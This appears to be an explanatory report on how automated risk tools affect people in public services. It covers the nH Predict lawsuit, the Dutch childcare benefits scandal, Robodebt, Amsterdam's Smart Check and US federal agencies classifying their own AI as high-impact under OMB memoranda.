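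The improvement came from testing many more people. The second model selected 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the first. Under either model, only about 3% of those selected had blood sugar in the diabetic range, which is only slightly better than chance, since 2.6% of the whole group did. That may be acceptable for a cheap blood test, but it would be a poor way to allocate a nurse's limited time.

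How much a proxy misses also depends on local conditions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses homelessness services as a proxy for homelessness. People who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas may never appear in the data. But most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, so the model counts service use over twelve months. The same proxy would probably miss more people in a warmer place.

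In public insurance, people can lose their coverage when their illness is missed. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026) simulates better ways to find medically frail adults in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, as states apply "community engagement" rules such as work requirements. The simulation relies on published estimates of how often records miss illness in different racial groups, and it assumes that features from several states' systems would work well together. It is a reason to test such a redesign, but it is much weaker evidence than the hospital study.

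### The lawsuit over nH Predict

nH Predict also makes predictions about care, and patients say an insurer used them to stop paying. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, developed the tool. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, says it compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. If the estimate comes from the length of past stays, it is also a proxy for need, because a typical stay may be too short for a particular patient.

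The families of two dead patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealthcare used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, according to Potter. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported that UnitedHealthcare calls the allegations unfounded and says medical directors make the decisions.

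The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated "90% error rate". The figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far below 90%, even if many of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong.

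No court has decided whether the tool caused wrongful denials. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) notes that the judge also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, regardless of how accurate the tool's predictions were.

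The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of its nH Predict tool, projected savings on care after a hospital stay, and reviews by the company's internal AI board. The company can withhold the source code and the medical guidelines behind the tool. The order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation report as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link but does not show that the tool caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong.

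One measure of damages proposed in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is the amount members overpaid in premiums for a review process they did not receive. This would compensate members for the reduced value of their policies, not for care that patients missed. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with regulators. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to sue on behalf of a class. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

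## Benefit fraud systems in the Netherlands and Australia

Benefits agencies exist to pay people what they are legally owed, but the Dutch and Australian governments both ran automated checks for overpayments and gave little weight to how a wrong accusation harms a family.

The Dutch state reimburses part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from 33.3% for families on high incomes to 96% for some on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and settles the account afterwards, so parents may have to repay some of the money. From 2011 the government pursued childcare benefit fraud more and more harshly, and the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Amnesty International's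 *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the software that helped choose which parents to investigate.

### What the Dutch model scored

The authority's benefits division used a "risk classification model" for childcare and housing benefits from April 2013 to November 2019. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), the finance ministry's data protection assessment of the model, defines the risk as the chance that officials would have to adjust or reject an application after checking it. This definition covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. The score expressed only that probability and did not reflect how much a check or a wrong correction would harm the parent.

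In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) explained how the model worked. Staff gave it thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The software found which indicators separated the two groups and gave each indicator a weight. Once a month, before payments went out, it scored every pending application from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and the number they checked depended on how many staff were free.

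The Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that officials reviewed about 92,000 applications selected by the risk classification model from 2014 to 2019, including 26,000 for childcare benefit. Some of the model's indicators were rather crude. One indicator for housing benefit was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably on the theory that applicants who gave a round figure had not copied it from their contract.

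### How nationality and income entered

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Not having it raised the score, while applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The Ministerie van Financiën gave two reasons for including the indicator: a criminal group had recently used people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, and staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes. The indicator lost its predictive value over the years, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019.

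The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated this practice in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. It found the nationality indicator unlawful because the tax authority could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory because the unequal treatment had no objective justification. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, and the model had no indicator for that.

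Of the childcare applicants officials checked, 21% had no Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. These shares imply that a non-Dutch applicant was about six times as likely to be checked as a Dutch one. The model combined many characteristics, so the citizenship indicator cannot explain all of this difference. Another characteristic was the age of a person's citizen service number, used partly to see how long they had been in the country. The median age of the number was 2 years in the checked group and 28 years among all recipients.

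The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found a smaller gap across all kinds of supervision in 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely, on average, to face supervisory action. That comparison includes Dutch citizens with a foreign background, whom the citizenship indicator treated as Dutch.

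Income also made a large difference. The magazine LINDA. reported that the Ministerie van Financiën had confirmed that low income had been an indicator since at least March 2016, and that a higher income lowered the score. According to the ministry, applicants in the checked group had an average income of €14,948, compared with €38,485 for all recipients. Only 23% of the checked group had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients. The ministry explains that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and therefore risk the largest repayments. This is true, but it also means that the model concentrated checks on the families least able to cope with a delay.

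### What followed a high score

A high score put the payment on hold until an official had looked at the application. New applicants waited a month, sometimes several. Parents who already received the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase they had asked for. The official saw neither the score nor the reason for it. An official who thought something was wrong would ask the parent for documents. If the parent did not send them, or the office failed to record them properly, the office could wrongly cut the benefit.

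Staff then used the results of these checks to train the model further. If the office lost a mother's papers and marked her application as incorrect, the model could have learned to treat similar parents as risky. The training data also included randomly chosen applications, which would have made the sample more balanced but would not have corrected the office's mistakes. As with the American patient score, the model was trained on the outcome that was available, here the office's decision, rather than on whether the application was actually correct.

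### What the law and officials did

Officials, not the model, decided whether a parent was entitled to the benefit. They applied an all-or-nothing reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. In a hypothetical case, a parent who had received €15,000 and paid €100 too little of her own share could owe the full €15,000.

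Officials could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. They did this with a rule that needed no learning algorithm. If the parent had received more than €10,000 a year or had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments.

The model influenced who was checked under a harsh law. The Ministerie van Financiën accepted that people who were more likely to be checked could also be more likely to suffer disproportionate harm, because officials who found a small error could impose a large penalty. Under a more lenient law, many of the model's false positives would have led only to a delay and a request for documents.

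Other parents came under suspicion through a separate anti-fraud team that investigated childcare organisations and their customers. Officials sometimes searched by nationality. In one case, a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to look into all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The two routes were connected, since a screening team could pass the model's scores to people working on these group investigations.

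All this makes it impossible to say how many people the model harmed. By October 2024 the government had recognised 37,700 parents as victims of the wider scandal, each of whom receives at least €30,000 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2024). More than 69,000 had come forward, and over 50,000 of them had completed or declined a full assessment. The government finished the remaining assessments by the end of 2025, so the total is probably higher now. The number also depends on who qualifies. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) told parliament that press reports of possible overcompensation had rightly raised questions.

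The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 for using nationality in the model and in searches for organised fraud, and for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline by the law firm Holla, records a further €3.7 million fine in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The two fines totalled €6.45 million, while compensating 37,700 parents at €30,000 each cost the state at least €1.1 billion. Fines that a minister pays to the state also cost the treasury nothing overall.

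### Whose losses the Dutch assessments listed

The public record seems to contain no pre-launch assessment of how the model, launched in 2013, could harm parents. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the model's human rights risks before using it. The ministry gave parliament more than seventy documents about the model, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources, but could not guarantee that the set was complete.

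The data protection assessment did cover claimants. It listed the rights that the process affected, including equality before the law and the presumption of innocence, and had a section on risks to the people whose data the model used. But the benefits division adopted it in March 2021, sixteen months after staff had last used the model and eight months after management had formally shut it down. EU law has required such assessments only since May 2018, so the division may have had no duty to write one in 2013, but it ran the model for about a year and a half after the duty began.

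In a passage on information security, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021) makes the directorate "that bears the risk" responsible for analysing and accepting it. This may be sensible for a server failure. If officials applied it to a wrongly stopped benefit, the wrong party would decide whether to accept the risk, because the family bears most of it.

The authorities had some warning. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the division's explanation, concluded that the rules did not discriminate by design but could do so in practice. In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The division evaluated the model's technical performance, its yield and the handling of cases while the model was in use, but the Ministerie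 van Financiën admits that staff did not reflect enough on the model's purpose or on its output as a whole.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urgently asked the tax administration in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) to plan how it would test its automated selection tools. The administration delivered a plan on 1 December 2025, and the authority sent its assessment, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the following February.

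### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did similar harm with much simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the earnings people had reported to its welfare agency, Centrelink, with annual income figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person did not supply better evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

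The Australian tax year runs from July to June. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses his job and claims benefits from January to June. He correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Averaging his annual income over the tax year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. The calculation is a simple division that gives the wrong answer for anyone with irregular work, and it involves no prediction or learned pattern.

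The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from Centrelink to the man. He had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old, and Centrelink no longer had to establish what he had earned each fortnight. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at at least about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence to the Royal Commission led the claimants to reopen the case. In 2024 an official inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached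 their code of conduct 97 times. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed its earlier refusal and said it would investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

Before Centrelink's automated debt system launched, ministers had a forecast of savings but not the legal warning that officials had received in 2014, when departmental lawyers advised that income averaging did not fit the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal to Cabinet left this advice out. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) records that the department had not modelled how many debts the system was likely to overstate, so its calculation left out false positives and the loss to the people affected.

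According to the Royal Commission, the Australian government expected Robodebt and related measures to save nearly A$4.8 billion, but they had a net cost of about A$565 million. An assessment centred on risks to the institution might have stopped Robodebt if it had taken legal exposure seriously, but that cost became clear only after claimants had gone to court.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023) also warns that even simple algorithms can do considerable damage, and that their harmful effects often go unnoticed while new technology gets the attention.

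### How a false positive becomes a saving

If risk means loss to the treasury, paying a fraudulent claim is an error, but refusing an honest one can look like a saving. It did for the invented agency, whose victims rarely appealed. The table below lists each possible outcome and shows what such an agency would do if it acted on its own accounts.

In this hypothetical example, each claim is worth €3,000, and stopping one costs the agency €100 in staff time. An honest claimant whose payment stops loses the €3,000 and another €2,000 through late fees, borrowing and missed work. The example assumes for now that nobody appeals. The combined figures for the agency and claimants don't count money as a gain for either side if that side has no right to it.

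| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency stops the claim** | Agency: costs €100. Together: costs €100 | Agency: gains €2,900. Together: costs €5,100 |
| **Agency pays the claim** | Agency: costs €3,000. Together: costs €3,000 | Agency: no error cost. Together: no error cost |

Let q be the probability that a claim is incorrect. On the agency's accounts, stopping it costs

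100q − 2,900(1 − q) = 3,000q − 2,900

while paying it costs 3,000q. Stopping the claim therefore looks €2,900 cheaper whatever q is, and an agency that looked only at these figures would stop every claim. On the joint accounts, stopping costs 100q + 5,100(1 − q), which is less than 3,000q only if q is above about 64%.

In practice an agency has to choose how aggressive to be. Say it receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are incorrect, and can set its software in one of two ways:

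| | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims stopped | 100 | 150 |
| Honest claims stopped | 20 | 1,000 |
| Agency alone | Costs €252,000 | Gains €2,735,000 |
| Agency and claimants together | Costs €412,000 | Costs €5,265,000 |

Compared with the cautious setting, the aggressive setting catches 50 more incorrect claims but also stops 980 more honest ones. This looks to the agency like a gain of nearly €3 million, but almost all of it is money the agency owes to honest claimants.

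Appeals reduce this incentive but may not remove it. Even if the agency eventually refunded every honest claimant, the aggressive setting would cost it €265,000 and the cautious one €312,000, so it would still prefer the aggressive setting. Honest claimants would lose €2 million to late fees, borrowing and missed work, compared with €40,000 under the cautious setting. The comparison would change only if the agency had to pay for that harm, or at least count it.

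The Dutch tax authority faced a version of the incentive in the first table, although few agencies would follow it to its conclusion because they have legal duties and conscientious staff. Amnesty International, citing the parliamentary inquiry, reports that the authority had to show that its data-driven fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Under such a rule, wrongful repayments count towards the target as much as correct ones. The rule gave officials little reason to look for false positives, but it does not prove that they knowingly took money from honest parents.

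### Why agencies still have to select claims

Fraud harms the public too. The criminals in the Bulgarian case registered people at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and took most of the money. Taxpayers lose from this, and so do honest claimants if politicians respond with harsher rules, as they did in the Netherlands. In both sets of accounts in the table, an incorrect claim that the agency pays costs €3,000.

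Officials also can't check everyone. About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, and the benefits division processes hundreds of thousands of changes every month. The division's director told investigators that the model was meant to catch mistakes before they led to large repayments. That aim was partly to help recipients, and the model might have worked reasonably well under a milder law.

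The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) argues that the government could not carry out its policies without algorithms. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. But the audit also found that only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements, so the general need for automation does little to justify any particular system.

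An agency without a model still has to choose whom to check. It can rely on caseworkers' hunches, which may be just as biased and are harder to inspect. Random checks would spread the burden evenly, but would trouble more honest people for each error found than a reasonably accurate model would. The agency has more control over the consequences of a check. If it kept paying until it had evidence of an error, and reclaimed only the amount overpaid, a false positive would harm a family much less. Some fraudsters would get away with more money, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight the agency gives to each kind of loss.

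### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer model

The city of Amsterdam tried to learn from the scandal when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), published by MIT Technology Review, describes the project. The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect its reasoning. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality, gender or age. The city also tested for bias, hired outside advisers and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients.

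The first version of Smart Check still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, which largely removed the gap in their tests. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. Smart Check also failed in its basic aim of investigating fewer people while finding more of the applications that had problems. The city ended the project that November.

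A short pilot can't show that every such model would fail, and the city deserves credit for measuring the errors and stopping. But its fairness tests compared error rates between groups. A model can pass such a test and still wrongly flag many people, as long as it does so evenly, and the test doesn't measure how much an investigation harms each of them. The council of benefit recipients had opposed the project before the pilot began for a more basic reason. Its members did not want the city to treat people who asked for help as possible fraudsters, even if it suspected all groups equally.

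## US federal agencies that classify their own AI

US federal agencies work under a rule that makes harm to the public the main reason for extra checks on AI, but each agency decides which of its own systems need those checks. The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are managed. The current version, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025), replaced memorandum M-24-10 from March 2024.

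### Six interests and one test

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
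- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

The first four mostly concern the people a system affects. The fifth is closer to a society-centred definition, and the sixth protects the government itself. The definition is mainly person-centred, because an agency does not have to consider how much an error would cost its own budget. It also leaves agencies less freedom than NIST's framework. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, note that an organisation with a high tolerance for risk can follow NIST's framework while doing little or nothing, whereas OMB specifies which impacts an agency must manage.

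An agency with a high-impact system must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep people in charge of it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal "when appropriate". OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and an agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Friedler and Selbst point out that the 2025 memorandum dropped earlier duties to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to offer a way to opt out.

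OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high impact. They include screening job applicants, allocating care in public insurance, deciding whether someone can keep a benefit and detecting fraud against government services. The Dutch childcare benefit model would fall into the fraud or benefits category. Australia's Robodebt scheme probably would not count as AI, because it divided a year's income by 26 and OMB excludes software that only follows rules people have written. Even a very simple statistical model can be covered if it learned from data.

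### How the 2024 test differed

Both memoranda use the phrase "a principal basis" in their definitions, but they differ in when OMB presumes that a listed use meets the definition and in how an agency can overturn that presumption. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presumed that a listed use met the definition if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome.

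| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the presumption for a listed use | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI serves as a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who can decide that the use falls outside the definition | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
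| What that person must produce | A documented risk assessment of the specific system and its context | Written documentation |
| When OMB receives it | Within 30 days | On request |

The 2025 presumption is nearly circular because it covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions, and such AI would usually meet the definition anyway. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, reads the presumption more broadly, treating every use in a listed category as high impact until an official documents why it is not. Under both memoranda, agencies must publish a summary of each decision that a listed use does not meet the definition, where the law allows.

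The Dutch model would be a hard case under the principal basis test. It should count as high impact because the score was the main reason for holding up payments. But an agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis for cutting anyone's benefit, since officials never saw it. The system would have been easier to classify under the 2024 trigger, because the score plainly influenced who faced a check.

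An agency that accepts the high-impact label can still ask for a waiver from particular duties. The chief AI officer must find in writing that a duty would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. Waiving one duty therefore requires a more senior official and more reporting than deciding that none of them apply.

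That gives an agency a reason to prefer relabelling. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed about 20 agencies' compliance plans and found none that said it had approved a waiver. But the plans came out about six months before the deadline, so some agencies may not have needed a waiver yet.

### What agencies reported for 2025

Federal agencies publish a list of their AI uses every year, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses. Agencies classified 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high impact. They reported that another 110 were among the uses OMB presumes to be high impact, but judged that these were not.

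Press reports disagree about how fast the inventory grew. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 uses from 41 agencies as of 23 January 2025, with 351 flagged as affecting rights or safety. An earlier release listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, according to FedScoop, and MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* (2024) reported that 227 were flagged. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reported a 105% increase in 2025, using the earlier total of 1,757. The increase from OMB's later total of 2,133 is 69%.

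Counts of the agencies in the 2025 inventory also differ. Government Executive and CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) both count 56 submitting agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the inventory from OMB's data file, counts 41, as does Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The larger number may include agencies that submitted a form but listed no individual uses, though neither Government Executive nor CDO Magazine explains it.

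Agencies differ greatly in how often they apply the label. This table uses OMB's 2024 counts and AI Analytics' 2025 counts.

| Agency | Flagged in 2024 | High impact in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 314 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 55 of 238 (23%) |
| Energy | 3 of 79 (4%) | 29 of 340 (9%) |
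| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1.5%) | 2 of 447 (0.4%) |
| NASA | 0 of 18 (0%) | 1 of 425 (0.2%) |
| All agencies | 351 of 2,133 (16.5%) | 445 of 3,611 (12.3%) |

Part of the overall fall comes from NASA, which began reporting hundreds of research projects. Without NASA, the share would have fallen from 16.6% to 13.9%. The health department's figure is harder to explain. The department labelled only two of all its uses high impact, though Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses in its inventory. Some gap with Veterans Affairs is to be expected, because Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, while the health department mostly funds, regulates and researches care.

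### The uses that lost the label

The overall share can change because agencies reclassified old systems or because they added new ones. To separate the two, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years under the same agency and name. Agencies had flagged 207 of these in 2024. They kept 175 of those flags (85%) and dropped 32. They also flagged eight other uses for the first time, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

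This is fairly reassuring about the systems Brookings could match. But those 207 are only 59% of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, because many agencies did not give their uses a stable identifier. If an agency both renamed and downgraded a system, that system would not appear in the comparison.

Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. The 32 include software that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB's wording is "a principal basis", which allows for several. An agency that looked for a single main basis would therefore exclude more systems than the memorandum allows. For example, it could exclude a threat score that weighs heavily in a decision because an agent's notes also weigh heavily.

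The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter called the test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the 2024 memorandum, told FedScoop that it is often hard to say whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, because most important systems inform a person who then decides. Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. That test would be much easier to apply, but it would also cover many trivial tools, such as a program that sorts a caseworker's mail.

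The high-impact label does not guarantee that the public learns about safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency managed the risks. AI Analytics reports an established appeals process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, but that total includes systems still in development, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires these details only for fully deployed ones. A blank field doesn't prove that the agency skipped the safeguard, but it leaves people outside the agency unable to check.

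Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop found that some added detail, while others removed the high-impact label. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes agencies for applying the label inconsistently, although the label determines whether they have to involve the public.

### Screening résumés under OPM's memorandum

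*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains how agencies should apply OMB's test for high-impact AI to recruitment. It gives the most detailed official account of when human review takes a system out of that category. OPM Director Kupor issued the memorandum on 27 August 2026. It gives OPM's views, and OMB's text prevails if the two conflict.

An agency that uses AI to compare résumés with a job's minimum qualifications is doing pre-employment screening, which OMB's list presumes to be high impact. The agency then has to determine what justifies each decision to keep or reject an applicant. OPM considers that the AI is typically not a principal basis for the decision if it finds and summarises the relevant parts of an application, and an authorised official then reviews the whole file, applies the qualification rules and justifies the result from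 the original documents. The AI's summary must refer to the specific documents, and the official must have access to them. The agency also has to check the tool's accuracy on samples, paying particular attention to rejections.

OPM classifies an AI use as high impact, even with human sign-off, if officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without independently reviewing the record, regardless of the official procedure. A use is also high impact if the official's written reason for rejecting someone merely repeats the AI's. For AI that scores or ranks candidates, the official must be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

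This is a sensible reading of the test because the answer depends on how people work, not just on whether a human is involved. But agencies have the most reason to want the exemption when there are many applications, which is also when full review is hardest. If a vacancy attracts 1,000 applications and each full file takes ten minutes to read, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours. Reading only the AI's summaries, at one minute each, takes about 17 hours, but by OPM's own account that makes the system high impact. A tool that points to the right page can make a full review faster, so the agency can save some of the 150-hour difference and keep the exemption, but it cannot save all of it.

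Rejections are the greatest concern. Suppose the software marks 700 of the 1,000 applicants as unqualified and is wrong about 35 of them. An official who reviews only the other 300 files will never see those 35 applications. The 35 people will receive an ordinary rejection, and the agency's hiring results will look normal because it will still fill the job.

OPM also has reasons to favour a generous reading of the rule. Its memorandum begins with the concern that agencies may be harming efficiency and quality by not adopting AI, and cites a target of reducing the average time to hire to 80 days. OPM is also adding AI features to the recruitment software it offers other agencies, so it both interprets the rule and provides AI. It supplies model wording for finding that a use is high impact and for finding that it is not. An agency that finds a use is not high impact must still protect applicants'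 data, apply veterans' preference correctly and keep an auditable record.

### How far reviewers defer to AI

OPM's exemption depends on officials forming their own judgement after seeing the AI's output. The 2024 memorandum defined the opposite, automation bias, as a tendency to "inordinately favor" automated suggestions and overlook contrary information.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people can be strongly inclined to follow AI recommendations when screening résumés. In its experiment, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no racial group, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even when they thought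 the recommendations were poor. The participants were not federal officials who had to justify each rejection from a file, so the 90% figure does not estimate what would happen under OPM's conditions. But the experiment shows that having a person involved in a decision is weak evidence of independent judgement.

Evidence from real work is more mixed. Doctors who worked with the hospital cost score corrected little of its racial gap, but staff on a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the county's tool display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

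The hotline staff could check the score against information from the call and the family's records. This supports OPM's insistence that officials have the original documents. But the documents help only if officials have time to read them, and OPM sets no minimum time per file or limit on an official's caseload.

### The case for letting agencies decide

Self-classification has advantages. The same type of software can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another, and the staff who use it know which decisions depend on it. Friedler and Selbst cite AI that detects invasive bullfrogs for the Interior Department and AI that assesses suicide risk among veterans. A doctor at Veterans Affairs can judge the suicide-risk tool better than a general technology official at OMB can. Friedler and Selbst also argue that OMB's one technical office could not oversee thousands of uses.

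A rough calculation supports them on cost. If a central reviewer spent one 40-hour week on each of the 3,611 uses, the reviews would take about 144,000 hours, or more than 70 people working full time for a year. Waiting for the results would also delay some useful systems, and a veteran at risk of suicide could be worse off as a result.

The argument is much weaker for the 110 uses that agencies removed from the presumed category. At a week each, two or three full-time staff in a central office could review all of them in about a year. The office would check only the cases where an agency departs from OMB's list, and agencies would still classify everything else. The 2024 memorandum came closer to this arrangement because it required agencies to send OMB their evidence within 30 days, although they did not have to wait for approval.

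The Netherlands Court of Audit found a similar problem in 2024, when it surveyed 70 Dutch government organisations about 433 AI systems. It warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because high-risk systems will have to meet stricter requirements under the EU AI Act. The Act also exempts minor tasks, and an organisation can claim this exemption for its own system. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, so neglect may matter as much as deliberate avoidance in leaving dangerous systems unlabelled.

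Agencies have an incentive to avoid labeling AI uses high impact because the label brings extra work, but that doesn't show they act on this incentive. US officials have legal duties, journalists read the inventories, and Veterans Affairs labels more than half of its AI uses high impact. Private employers who assess their own hiring software usually face less public scrutiny than federal agencies do.

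### Telling an honest downgrade from avoidance

An agency can have good reasons to remove a label. It might change its procedure so that staff decide before they see the AI's output, or discover that a tool never affected individuals. The 2025 definition may also exclude a system that the 2024 presumption included. This possibility makes the 32 downgrades and eight upgrades hard to interpret, because a narrower test would produce more downgrades even if every official applied it honestly.

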